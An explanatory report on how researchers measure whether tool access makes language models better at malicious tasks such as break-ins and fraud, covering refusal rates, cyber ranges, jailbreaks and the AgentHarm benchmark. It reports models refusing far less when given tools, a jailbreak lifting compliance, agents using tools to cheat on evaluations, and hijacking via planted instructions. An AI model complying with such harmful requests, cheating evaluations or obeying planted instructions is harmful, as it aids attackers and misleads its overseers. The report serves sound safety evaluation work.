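# Does Tool Access Make Language Models More Effective for Malicious Tasks? How the Effect Is Measured and What Has Been Found

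## Tool access, and what it can change about misuse

A language model on its own produces text. Developers can connect it to tools, external software that it can use to fetch information or take actions, such as a search engine, a command line, an email account, a phone line, or a program that predicts how molecules behave. Most people use these tools for tasks like writing reports or fixing bugs, but some want to use them to break into a company's network or defraud strangers. A tool's contribution to such misuse is the difference between what the same model, or the same person, achieves with it and without it.

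Tool access often makes language models a good deal more effective at malicious tasks, though the size of the effect depends on the model, the tool and the task, and is sometimes zero. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test in which the consulting firm set 18 models to break into a live network. Only Anthropic's Claude Mythos finished, but a cheap harness then closed the gap. A harness, which some researchers call "scaffolding", is the instructions and software that give a model tools, memory and turns. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found much less benefit from tools in two systems that write and run code to answer questions about images. Versions without tools also solved 93% and 96% of the problems that these systems solved with them.

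### How a tool call works

Suppose a listener asks a chat application for the most popular song on a radio station, an example that AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, uses in its documentation. The model cannot know this week's chart from its training. With a tool, the exchange runs as follows, in the sequence that Anthropic's *How tool use works* sets out:

1. The application sends the model the question, together with a description of each available tool: its name, what it does and what inputs it takes. Here there is one tool, which looks up a station's chart.
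2. Instead of an answer, the model writes a structured request containing the name of the tool and the name of the station.
3. The application reads the request and runs the lookup.
4. The application sends the conversation back to the model with the result added.
5. The model answers the listener or writes another request, in which case steps 3 and 4 repeat.

An agent is a model that runs in such a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. "The model never runs anything on its own," Anthropic writes; separate software carries out each request. For web search, that software often runs on the AI company's own server. For most other tools, it is an application that the user or a developer wrote. Whoever writes the application decides what the model can access, so a malicious user who writes one can choose the tools. The company that hosts the model still sees the requests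 and results in the conversation, but no company sees them if the user downloads the model and runs it privately.

How well a model uses a tool depends on the tool's format as well as its function. Anthropic publishes standard formats for common tools such as the command line and the browser, and has trained its Claude models on thousands of successful runs with them. Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same job, and recovers from errors better when using them. A test that gives a model an unfamiliar version of a tool may therefore understate how much the tool can help it.

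### What each kind of tool adds

| What the tool adds | Examples | The limit of a text-only model that it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Web search, databases, file reading | The model has only its training data and what the user types |
| Computation | Calculators, code interpreters, simulations | The model must work everything out in words and cannot check an answer by running it |
| Action on other systems | Command line, browser control, payments, laboratory equipment | The model can describe a step but cannot take it |
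| Contact with people | Email, messaging, phone calls | The model can draft a message, but the user must deliver it and bring back the reply |
| Packaged expertise | Written procedures with scripts, attack toolkits | The model may lack a specialist's know-how, or have a sound plan and get the working steps wrong |

The first four rows subdivide a simpler scheme from NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, which the US standards institute published in August 2025 after a workshop with about 140 experts. That scheme sorts tools into perception, reasoning and action, and puts phone calls under action alongside robotic arms. Contact with people has its own row here because fraud depends on it. NIST also separates tools that can only read from tools that can write, or change something. An agent that controls a whole computer can do much more about what it finds on a web page than an agent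 that only reads the open web to compile a report.

Packaged expertise is a borderline case under the definition. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied "skills", which are folders of instructions, templates and scripts that a harness loads when an agent needs them. A skill has no effect until the harness gives it to the model. An attack toolkit is closer to an ordinary tool because it is software that turns a high-level intention, such as moving to another machine, into working technical steps.

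Real tools fit into more than one row of the table. A command line can download a document, run a calculation and alter a remote machine, so an evaluator who gives a model a command line adds at least three capabilities at once.

In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 publicly available agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. Tools that act on the outside world rose from 27% to 65% of use over that period, as measured by downloads. Stein could not observe whether anyone ran the tools after downloading them. Most of the action tools are for medium-stakes work such as editing files.

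### Three routes from a tool to more harm

Tool access can most obviously change misuse by increasing a model's ability, meaning how often it completes a task when it tries. Some of the gain comes from the actions that tools make possible. For example, a model can't send an email without a mail tool, however intelligent it is. Some also comes from feedback, because a model that can run the program it writes can see the error message and try again.

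Li and colleagues measured how much packaged expertise improves performance on harmless tasks. They ran 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, with and without skills written by human experts. With skills, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and on the seven cybersecurity tasks it rose from 29.5% to 48.4%. This matters for misuse because expertise can make up for using a weaker model. In the same harness, GLM 5.1 went from 32.7% to 58.4% with skills, past the 51.5% that the stronger GPT-5.5 reached without them. There were only seven cybersecurity tasks, and none was an attack on anyone, so the results are better evidence that expertise can help a model than of how much it would increase the danger of misuse.

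A tool can also raise compliance, which is how often a model tries to carry out a harmful request instead of refusing it. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight downloadable models the same harmful requests, once as plain conversation and once with tools and an instruction to act. Refusals fell in all eight, by between 15.5 and 84.4 percentage points. The largest drop was in Llama-3.1-8B, which refused 94.1% of the requests in conversation and 9.6% with tools and the instruction. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) also reports fewer refusals with tools, in models that handle images as well as text.

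A model's success rate on harmful requests is the share it attempts (compliance) multiplied by the share of those attempts it completes (ability). For example, a hypothetical model that attempts one in ten requests and completes half of those succeeds on 5% of all requests. If a tool leaves its ability unchanged but leads it to attempt nine in ten, it succeeds on 45%. Someone who looked only at the totals might conclude that the tool had made the model far more skilled.

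The last way tool access can change misuse is by lowering its cost or widening its reach. A fraudster can hold one phone conversation at a time, while software can hold many. Stein points out that tools for running code were already used for cyber espionage in 2025, and that narrower products such as password guessers could further lower the barriers to crime if many people adopted them. Running an agent can also be very cheap. In *AgentHarm*, Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2025) tested agents on harmful tasks that each take several tool calls. One pass through the 264 public tasks with OpenAI's GPT-4o cost between one and four dollars at September 2024 prices, or roughly a cent a task. But the tools were imitations and the tasks were fairly easy, so a real crime would cost more.

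### Why a tool may add nothing, or do damage

Some tasks need no tool. Anthropic advises developers against tools for summaries, translation and general-knowledge questions, since the model can answer from training and every call adds at least one round trip. The image systems that Guo and colleagues studied often didn't need tools either. When one of them, DeepEyesV2, called a tool, its answer changed from wrong to right in 9.3% of cases and from right to wrong in 9.4%, compared with its answers without tools. It also wrote more with tools, averaging 445 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) per problem, compared with 413 without.

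This result does not apply directly to crime. Questions about a picture contain most of what the model needs to answer them, but a model cannot break into a network at all without a command line or a similar tool.

In other cases the tool supplies something useful but the model fails to use it. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the weakest model that Li and colleagues tested, gained only 4.1 points from the expert-written skills, while the largest gain was 25.7. Three systems that wrote their own skills first scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than they did with no skills. Some never found the files they had written, some spent their effort on writing them, and some followed advice that was confident but wrong. Even expert advice can lower scores. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on agent skills, notes that curated skills lowered scores on 16 of 84 tasks in an earlier version of the same benchmark. The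 largest drop was 39.3 points. The model already did such tasks well, and the guidance conflicted with what it would otherwise have done.

### Misuse, accidents and hijacking

Tools also create two problems that are easy to confuse with misuse: accidents and hijacking. In an accident, a user with an innocent purpose gives an agent write access and the agent does damage, such as deleting a live database, which has happened. In hijacking, which security researchers call prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page or file, and an innocent user's agent reads them and follows them as though they came from the user. In misuse, the user wants the harm. For example, one task written by Andriushchenko and colleagues directly asks an agent to find a forger and order a false passport.

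Only misuse in this narrow sense is relevant here, but the term is used in different ways. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) counts both deploying an agent for harm and hijacking someone else's agent as "misuse", which is reasonable for a lawmaker because someone is to blame in both cases. The two need to be measured separately, because web access exposes an agent to planted instructions whether or not it makes a malicious user more effective. The remedies also differ, since an agent should keep following its user's instructions when someone else tries to hijack it, but refuse them when the user is malicious.

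In *AgentHazard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, in three harnesses and recorded harmful behaviour in 57.8%, 64.1% and 74.7% of cases. The spread is good evidence that the harness affects how often the model behaves harmfully. But some of the test cases hide the harmful instruction in a file, and others break a harmful aim into innocent-looking steps, so the percentages do not measure how much a harness would help a criminal who asked directly for what he wanted.

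### Test grounds and safeguards

Much of the best evidence concerns computer break-ins, because a break-in clearly succeeds or fails. Evaluators use two main kinds of test. A capture-the-flag challenge, or CTF, is a security puzzle in which the attacker has to find a secret string hidden in a deliberately flawed system. Finding the string proves that the break-in worked. Each CTF tests a particular skill. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising or testing attacks, and an attacker has to chain many steps across several machines to get through it.

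Capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs) and cyber ranges can give different impressions of the same model. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model solved 73% of expert-level CTFs. It completed "The Last Ones", a 32-step range that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours, in 3 of 10 attempts. The range had no active defenders, and the model paid no penalty for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Eight months after the earlier report, both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run.

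AISI ran the harder test with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. Safeguards are measures to stop a model from helping with harm. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and add filters that block harmful inputs and outputs. They may also monitor accounts and restrict the ones that look risky. OpenAI does all of this, and it gives accounts that it rates as higher risk a model that refuses a broader range of cyber requests. On the company's own set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety measures), Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A test without safeguards measures what the model can do, which is usually more than a stranger with an ordinary account could get out of it.

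### What the criminal already has

Criminals could already do harm without language models. Search engines find the names of a company's staff. Free software scans networks, guesses passwords and exploits known flaws, and security professionals have published manuals on how to use it. Textbooks and journals cover a great deal of chemistry. A model with tools adds to the danger only to the extent that it helps someone do more than these resources allow, or do the same things faster or more cheaply.

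This baseline differs from the one used to measure the tool effect, which is the difference in success between a model with a tool and the same model without it. A search tool, for example, may greatly improve a model's answers about recent events but give little to a user who could have run the same search. The user can gain much more when the model knows how to use software that the user does not, as when a tester in 2023 connected GPT-4 to chemistry search and planning programs.

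Suppose a model completes 10% of a set of break-ins without a command line and 60% with one. The tool effect is 50 percentage points, regardless of who uses the model. Suppose also that, with ordinary hacking software, a novice completes 5% of the same break-ins and a professional completes 70%. Handing the work to the model with a command line would raise the novice's success rate by 55 points and lower the professional's by 10, though the professional might still use the model to attack more targets in the same week. Judging the danger of a tool effect therefore requires a threat model, which is a statement of who would misuse the system, for what, and with which skills and resources. The baseline also changes once anyone can download a capable model and a harness for it, because both then count among the tools a criminal already has.

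## Comparing the same model with and without a tool

The tool effect is a subtraction:

tool effect = success rate with the tool − success rate without the tool

An evaluator can also divide the success rate with the tool by the rate without it. This ratio and the difference between the rates can rank tools differently. A tool that raises a model's success rate from 1% to 4% quadruples it but adds only 3 percentage points, while one that raises it from 40% to 80% only doubles it but adds 40. The difference is usually the better guide to harm because it measures the extra successes. Ratios are also unstable when success is rare, since one more lucky run in a hundred can turn 1% into 2%, and the ratio is undefined if the model never succeeds without the tool.

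### What has to stay the same

The subtraction isolates the tool only if nothing else changes between the two conditions.

| Held fixed | What a change would do |
|---|---|
| Model version | A newer release may do better with or without the tool |
| Tasks | One set may be easier than the other |
| Prompt | Extra advice would look like an effect of the tool |
| Token budget (how much text the model may read and write in one attempt) | One condition would get longer to work |
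| Number of attempts | More tries make at least one success likelier |
| Scoring | A more lenient grader would look like an effect of the tool |

The prompt has to tell the model what the tool does, so it can't be completely identical in both conditions. The evaluator must still choose between keeping the rest of the wording the same and writing the best prompt for each condition. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a similar choice in comparing different models. It was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. It advises evaluators always to keep the scoring the same, but allows them to vary the prompt when they want to know the most a model can do. When the comparison is between having a tool and not having one, using the same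 wording isolates the effect of the tool, while writing separate prompts compares two well-built systems. Both are reasonable, as long as the evaluator reports which one they used. With either choice, the evaluator needs a separate test to distinguish a model's ability from its willingness to try.

### Equal tokens or equal money

Token budgets are awkward to match because a tool's output uses up tokens. A model that searches the web has to read the pages it finds, and in most harnesses it rereads them at every later step. Matching token budgets measures the tool's effect on a model that can process a fixed amount of text. An evaluator who wants to know what an attacker could achieve with a fixed sum of money can match spending instead. The results can differ because some tools have a fee for each call and providers usually charge more for the text a model writes than for the text it reads.

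A gain can disappear when budgets are closer to equal. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) compares a plain web-browsing agent with agents that have extra modules for skills or memory. The plain agent, which was allowed more steps, had the highest average success rate with all three models tested. On one set of Reddit tasks, the agents with modules used more tokens in 10 steps than the plain agent did in 15.

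For misuse, money is often the more natural unit. The security company Irregular, which worked with UK AISI on *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, proposes measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. It tends to fall at first as the budget grows, because more runs reach a solution, and then to rise as runs that won't succeed go on for longer. In AISI's tests, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. A serious attacker could easily afford that, but it is harder for evaluators, who need to run many tasks several times each.

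### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A model tries 100 tasks once with a tool and once without it, with these results:

| | Solved without the tool | Not solved without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Solved with the tool** | 18 | 17 |
| **Not solved with the tool** | 2 | 63 |

The model solves 18 + 17 = 35 tasks with the tool and 18 + 2 = 20 without it, so the effect is 15 percentage points and the ratio is 1.75. The 81 tasks with the same result in both conditions cancel out, so the effect is (17 − 2) ÷ 100.

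The uncertainty also depends mainly on the 19 tasks where the results differ. If b is the number solved only with the tool, c the number solved only without it, and n the total, the standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n = √(19 − 2.25) ÷ 100 ≈ 0.041

or 4.1 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so it runs from about 7 to 23 points.

If only the totals, 35 and 20, were available, they would have to be treated as results from two unrelated sets of tasks, and the interval would run from about 3 to 27 points. The paired interval is narrower because a hard task tends to be hard in both conditions, and comparing each task with itself removes the effect of that shared difficulty. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends this item-by-item comparison for the same reason.

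Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty, even with pairing. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared harnesses on 50 programming tasks and found a largest gap of 8 points, with a 95% interval from 0 to 18. A tool effect of that size on 50 tasks could easily be due to chance.

If the model tries each task ten times, the evaluator should average the attempts for each task before comparing. Treating 1,000 attempts at 100 tasks as independent results would make the interval much too narrow, since attempts at the same task tend to have similar results. NIST favours statistical models that account for this grouping, and has found that they often estimate the uncertainty in benchmark scores more precisely than current methods.

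### Repeated attempts change the answer

An attacker who fails can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a model succeeds 10% of the time without a tool and 30% of the time with it:

| Attempts | Without the tool | With the tool | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
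| 1 | 10% | 30% | 20 points | 3.0 |
| 4 | 34% | 76% | 42 points | 2.2 |
| 10 | 65% | 97% | 32 points | 1.5 |
| 50 | 99.5% | almost 100% | 0.5 points | 1.0 |

The ratio falls steadily, while the difference rises and then falls. No single row gives the true effect. The first row applies to an attacker who gets one chance before the victim notices, and the later rows apply to one who can fail without being noticed.

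The table also shows why the choice between counting tokens and counting money matters. If an attempt with the tool costs four times as much as one without it, the same money buys one attempt with the tool or four without. The model has a 30% chance of succeeding in the one attempt with the tool and a 34% chance of succeeding at least once in the four without it, so at equal cost the tool slightly lowers the chance of success.

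Tasks don't all have the same chance of success, and a model may never solve some of them however often it tries. Applying the formula to an average success rate therefore tends to exaggerate the benefit of repetition. Repetition still matters a good deal, though. In the joint testing exercise described below, two models each had ten attempts at each of 79 security puzzles. One model had both successes and failures on 49% of the puzzles, and the other on 57%.

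### Floors and ceilings

A tool effect of zero can mean that the tool is useless or that the test could not show a difference. The model may score 0% with and without the tool because the tasks are far too hard (a floor effect), or near 100% both times because they are far too easy (a ceiling effect). Ceiling effects are now a problem in security testing. UK AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in its suite of narrow cyber tests, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Scores that high leave little room for a tool to improve them.

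A token budget can also create a floor effect. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026), a weaker model repaired 11.1% of a set of faulty programs with no token limit, but it repaired none under any of the limits tested. All 108 of its limited runs ran out of tokens. Anyone who tested a tool on that model under those limits could have concluded that the tool had no effect.

The harness can also affect the measured difference. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes harnesses that carry out every critical step themselves, which makes strong and weak models score alike. A harness that leaves everything to the model gives weak models scores of zero, and it is hard to tell whether they made a bad decision or just failed to copy out their results. Evaluators should therefore publish the success rates with and without the tool, along with the difference.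 Partial credit can also help, as in AISI's range "The Last Ones", which counts how many of 32 steps the model completes.

### Several tools at once

Testing one tool at a time can miss its effect when tools depend on each other or can replace each other. A search engine that finds a description of a flaw may be useless until the model also has a command line to test it. In that case, adding either tool alone shows no effect, although adding both has a large one. If two tools do the same job, the model performs just as well when either is removed, but removing both would greatly reduce its performance.

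Testing every combination of tools shows whether the effect of one depends on another. With two tools, this means testing the model with neither, each one alone, and both. *APT-Agent* (2026) does this for two components of a harness for penetration testing, which is breaking into a system to find its weaknesses. One component corrects faulty actions and the other removes redundant ones. The agent succeeded in 38 of 70 runs with neither, 46 with only the first, 50 with only the second, and 59 with both. The first component added 8 successes on its own and 9 when the second was present, so its effect barely depended on the second. Comparing the full agent with a version missing one component would not have shown this.

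The number of combinations doubles with each component added. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) needed 32 configurations to cover every combination of five components, one of which was tool use as a whole. Most evaluators lack the resources to test every tool this way, which is one reason good estimates for individual tools are scarce.

### Removing Python or the command line

The International Network encountered the problem of substitute tools in a joint exercise published in January 2026. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of fraud, data leaks and cybersecurity. In the cybersecurity part, which AISI led, evaluators tested two openly released models, called Model E and Model F, on two sets of capture-the-flag challenges. Cybench has 40 professional-level tasks, and Intercode has 79 that were much easier for the models. Each model had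 ten attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

In the standard setup, the models had one tool for running Python programs and others for typing commands. When the evaluators removed either the Python tool or the command-line tools and reran the tests, success fell slightly. Model E lost the most when the command-line tools were missing, while Model F did about equally well without either. A statistical analysis of all the variations found no significant effect from removing individual tools.

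Token use changed much more. On Intercode, removing the Python tool raised Model E's token use 13-fold, by 604 million tokens, and Model F's 120-fold, by 372 million. Averaged over 790 attempts, the increases were roughly 760,000 and 470,000 tokens per attempt.

The success rates fell only slightly because the evaluators had removed the tools from the harness but left Python and the command line installed on the machine. Models without the Python tool ran Python from the command line, and models without the command-line tools issued commands from inside Python programs. Without the command-line tools, Model F also used a text-editing tool nearly twice as often, and Model E used it seven times as often. The experiment therefore measured the loss of a convenient interface, and the small drop in success is no evidence of how the models would do if they couldn't run programs or commands at all.

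The comparison had flaws even as a test of the interface. The prompts still told the models that the missing tools were available, and the models sometimes tried to call them, so some of the extra tokens may have come from the misleading prompts rather than the missing tools. The large token budget also hid part of the effect of removing tools. In the standard setup, gains on Intercode slowed after about 150,000 tokens, so a limit of a few hundred thousand would have been enough. Many of the longer runs without the Python tool might have failed under that limit.

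Success rates on Cybench had little room to fall. In a related comparison of prompts, Model E succeeded in about 10% of attempts on Cybench and Model F in about 8%. The test machines also had faults, such as missing files and broken internet access. A keyword search found signs of these faults in 13% of Model E's failed attempts on Intercode and 40% of Model F's. Such faults can stop a model from succeeding with or without the tool, which pushes the measured effect towards zero.

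Seah and colleagues recognise the main problem and suggest removing Python from the machine or blocking commands from inside it in future tests. *LEGION* (2026) reports a similarly small effect in defensive work, where GPT-5.5 investigated simulated attacks. Removing tools with built-in detection and giving the model less information about known threats changed little apart from the amount of evidence it found. The model kept its other tools, which may have made up for the ones it lost.

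### The TU Delft experiment

A bachelor's thesis from TU Delft, *Measuring LLM Tool-Use Efficiency in Cryptographic Capture-the-Flag Competitions* (Iordache, 2026), comes closer to measuring the capability itself. Iordache gave three models 15 code-breaking puzzles at three levels of access. At the first level, a model could read the files and reason about them but not run anything. The second added Python with its standard library, and the third let the model install any software from the internet. Each model tried each puzzle three times at each level, for 405 runs in total.

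| Level of access | Attempts that succeeded | Puzzles solved at least once by any model |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and reasoning only | 5.2% | 13.3% |
| Python with its standard library | 43.0% | 60.0% |
| Any software | 39.3% | 66.7% |

Letting the models run code raised success by 37.8 points. Iordache thinks this is because the models often knew which attack to use but could not do the exact arithmetic in words. Adding open access to software lowered success per attempt by 3.7 points but raised the share of puzzles solved at least once by 6.7 points. An attacker would therefore do better with open access if they had many tries, but slightly better with plain Python if they had only one.

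The effect of tool access varied widely between puzzles, which the averages don't show. Success on one puzzle rose from 11% with standard Python to 89% with open access, because the models could install a ready-made function for the hard part. On two classical ciphers, running code lowered success by 5.6 percentage points, or one run out of 18. The models solved none of the stream-cipher or hash puzzles at any level of tool access, so those puzzles were too hard to show a difference between levels.

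Open access also affected the models differently. It lowered the success rate of Claude 4.5 Haiku by 15.6 points, made no difference to Grok 4.1, and raised the success rate of the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 by 4.4 points. Iordache concludes that a model needs a certain level of reasoning ability to manage many tools. That is plausible, but the reasoning model's gain was two extra successes in 45 runs, so the evidence for a threshold is weak.

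The 37.8-point difference is more reliable, though it is probably larger than a random set of puzzles would give, because Iordache chose mostly puzzles where tools seemed likely to help. He also enforced the levels of access largely through the prompt, reminding models without tools at every step that they could not use any, so the prompts differed as well as the tools. Allowing more than five minutes per run might have increased the effect, since 75 of the 77 failures with standard Python were timeouts. The limit probably also lowered the score for open access, since installing software takes time.

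A model with internet access may also look up the answer. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has found agents using their tools to cheat on evaluations, which raises the score without any gain in ability. Iordache forbade the models to search for solutions, and the logs showed no visits to sites that publish them.

### The harness can matter as much as the tool

Models always use tools through a harness, and changing the harness alone can change a score by as much as many tools do. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness.

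*Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider spread on security tasks. The researchers ran one model in five harnesses on 33 challenges from Cybench. Two harnesses solved 15, two solved 10 and one solved 7. The two that solved 15 cost $5,122 and $1,713 to run. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the model and two of the harnesses, but neither of its harnesses was among the top two. The harness that solved 7 also had its own limits on spending and number of turns, which may explain part of the gap.

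In other tests, the harness affects token use more than success. Vats and Golev found gaps of 0 to 8 points in pass rates, but the least efficient harness used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as the most efficient. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a small model completed the same task with 17,416 tokens in one harness and 2.4 million in another.

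These results limit how far a tool effect measured in one harness can be generalised. The harness may present the tool badly or already provide some of its functions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that models' rankings held up well across harnesses on some benchmarks but poorly on others, and it recommends testing models in several harnesses. The same advice applies to tools. If the effect is 20 points in one harness and 2 in another, explaining the difference is more useful than averaging the two.

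### Compute-equivalent gain

An older approach expresses a tool's benefit as an amount of training. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, wanted to compare improvements measured on different benchmarks, where 5 points on one might mean much more than 5 on another. They proposed "compute-equivalent gain", which takes four steps:

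1. Measure a model's performance without the tool, and record its training compute, C.
2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same compute that has the tool.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the tool would need to match that performance.
4. Divide C′ by C.

For example, researchers trained a small model, Toolformer, to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute. Its gain on those tests was therefore more than 20. WebGPT, which could browse the web, had a gain of more than 13 on a set of questions. Teaching Toolformer to use its tools took about 0.1% of the original training compute, and teaching WebGPT to browse took about 0.01%.

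The measure showed that tools could substitute for larger models at little cost, but it is rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and often compared models from different developers, so other differences between the models affect the numbers. They have little confidence in any single estimate. A gain of 20 on arithmetic also doesn't make a model 20 times better in general, since a calculator helps with little else. Later work from MIRI examines a similar trade-off between computation in training and in use. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a model with a tenth of the training compute needs about 25 times as much computation in use to make up for it.

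Because someone can add a better tool after a model's release, Davidson and colleagues also suggested a "safety buffer", meaning that developers would apply protective measures before a model reaches the level of ability considered dangerous.

### How weak elicitation understates the effect

Elicitation is the effort an evaluator makes, through prompts, tools and budget, to bring out a model's full ability. Too little elicitation usually lowers scores. It also makes the measured tool effect smaller if it lowers the score with the tool more than the score without it. This can easily happen by accident, because a model with a command line can use more budget to keep testing ideas and fixing its mistakes, while a model without tools may quickly run out of useful things to try.

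In another invented case, a model with a budget of one million tokens succeeds on 15% of tasks without a tool and 20% with it. A larger budget doesn't change the success rate without the tool, but each doubling adds 5 points with it. At 16 million tokens, after four doublings, the rates are 15% and 40%. The tool's effect has grown from 5 points to 25, so an evaluator who tested only up to one million tokens would have missed most of it.

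Real results follow a similar pattern. UK AISI found that success on its cyber tasks rose by about the same amount with each doubling of the token budget. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and no model it tested completed "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million. Its *More compute, more capability* reports that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit, and do little when feedback is weak or absent. Tools often supply that feedback.

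Older or weaker models may gain nothing from the extra budget. In the joint exercise, doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no additional successes. Model E hit the limit in about 81% of its failed attempts on Cybench, but it was mostly repeating itself. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends showing success at a range of budgets and comparing models at matched ones. The same approach for a tool is to plot one curve with it and one without it. If the gap is still widening at the largest budget tested, the measured effect is probably too low.

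Weak elicitation can also exaggerate a tool's effect. If the model without the tool gets a confusing prompt or too little room to reason, its score will be too low and the tool will look more helpful than it is. Evaluators need to try seriously to get the model's best performance in both conditions, including the one they expect to score lower.

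## How tools change whether a model refuses

A tool can raise a model's success on harmful tasks through its compliance, its ability or both. To tell them apart, an evaluator can split the success rate, estimating ability from only the requests that the model attempts:

harmful success = compliance × success given compliance

A model might attempt 10% of requests in chat and complete 50% of those, for a success rate of 5%. With tools, it might attempt 40% and complete 60% of those, for a success rate of 24%. That 4.8-fold rise is a 4-fold rise in compliance multiplied by a 1.2-fold rise in ability.

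The total gain of 19 percentage points can't be fully divided between the two changes. The change in compliance alone would have added 15 points, since 40% × 50% is 20%, up from 5%, and the change in ability alone would have added 1. The remaining 3 points appear only when both change.

Better refusal training could undo the 4-fold part but not the 1.2-fold part, which is the only part that matters for someone running a downloaded model with its refusals removed.

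### Refusals change which tasks the model attempts

The split is misleading when the model refuses some kinds of task more than others. In an invented example, a model receives 100 requests, half easy and half hard. With or without tools, it completes 80% of the easy tasks it attempts and 20% of the hard ones. In chat it attempts 20 easy tasks and no hard ones, and completes 16. With tools it attempts 40 of each, and completes 32 easy tasks and 8 hard ones. Success given compliance falls from 80% to 50%, which looks like a loss of ability even though the model's ability on every task is unchanged. If the model instead attempted hard tasks in chat but refused them with tools, the split would show a false gain in ability.

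Evaluators can reduce this problem by using benign twins, which are harmless tasks with the same steps as the harmful ones. The model has little reason to refuse them, so evaluators can measure its ability on the whole set. In the invented case, the model would complete 50% of the twins in both conditions, correctly showing no change in ability. Evaluators can also test with safeguards switched off, as some do for computer break-ins, but that usually requires the developer's cooperation.

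Each harmless twin has to be as hard as the harmful task it is based on, which is difficult to guarantee once the content changes. A full comparison also needs four measurements, because the harmful tasks and their twins must each be tested with and without the tool.

### AgentHarm

The best-known set of benign twins is in AgentHarm, Andriushchenko and colleagues' test of harmful multi-step tasks. AgentHarm has 110 base tasks, ten for each of 11 types of harm, including fraud, cybercrime, harassment, drugs and terrorism. Each task comes in four versions that differ in how much detail the request gives and whether it hints at the first tool to use. The tools are imitations, so the search engine returns a fixed list of results and the email tool sends nothing. One harmful task involves a false passport, and in its benign twin the agent has to find the UK consulate's website and report a lost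 passport by email.

AgentHarm scores completion and refusal separately. A human-written checklist gives partial credit for steps such as calling the right tools in the right order or writing to the right address. A language model checks all of the agent's messages for refusals, because an agent sometimes refuses only after using several tools.

In 2024, GPT-4o refused 48.9% of the harmful tasks and had an average completion score of 48.4%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85.2% and scored 13.5%, while Mistral Large 2 refused 1.1% and scored 82.2%. A simple jailbreak cut Claude's refusal rate to 16.7%. Claude scored 81.9% on the harmful tasks it then accepted, almost the same as its 82% on the harmless versions, so the jailbreak made it comply far more often without changing its ability.

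Results for other versions of these models show the selection problem. They come from *AgentHarm Benchmark*, a leaderboard that a team at Princeton University maintains:

| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Score on harmful tasks not refused | Score on twins not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 16.5% | 71.0% | 74.1% |
| GPT-4o | 47.2% | 82.6% | 82.7% |
| o1-mini | 72.2% | 49.9% | 62.5% |
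| o1 | 75.6% | 54.9% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.1% | 37.6% | 31.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.1% | 92.0% | 80.5% |

The last two columns nearly agree for the two models that refused least, but they differ in both directions for the others. Claude probably accepted easier tasks than average. OpenAI's o1 may have accepted harder ones, or it may have started tasks and then held back. Andriushchenko and colleagues saw GPT-4o start a task and then hold back. When asked to post a message encouraging self-harm, it sometimes called the first tool and then wrote a message discouraging self-harm.

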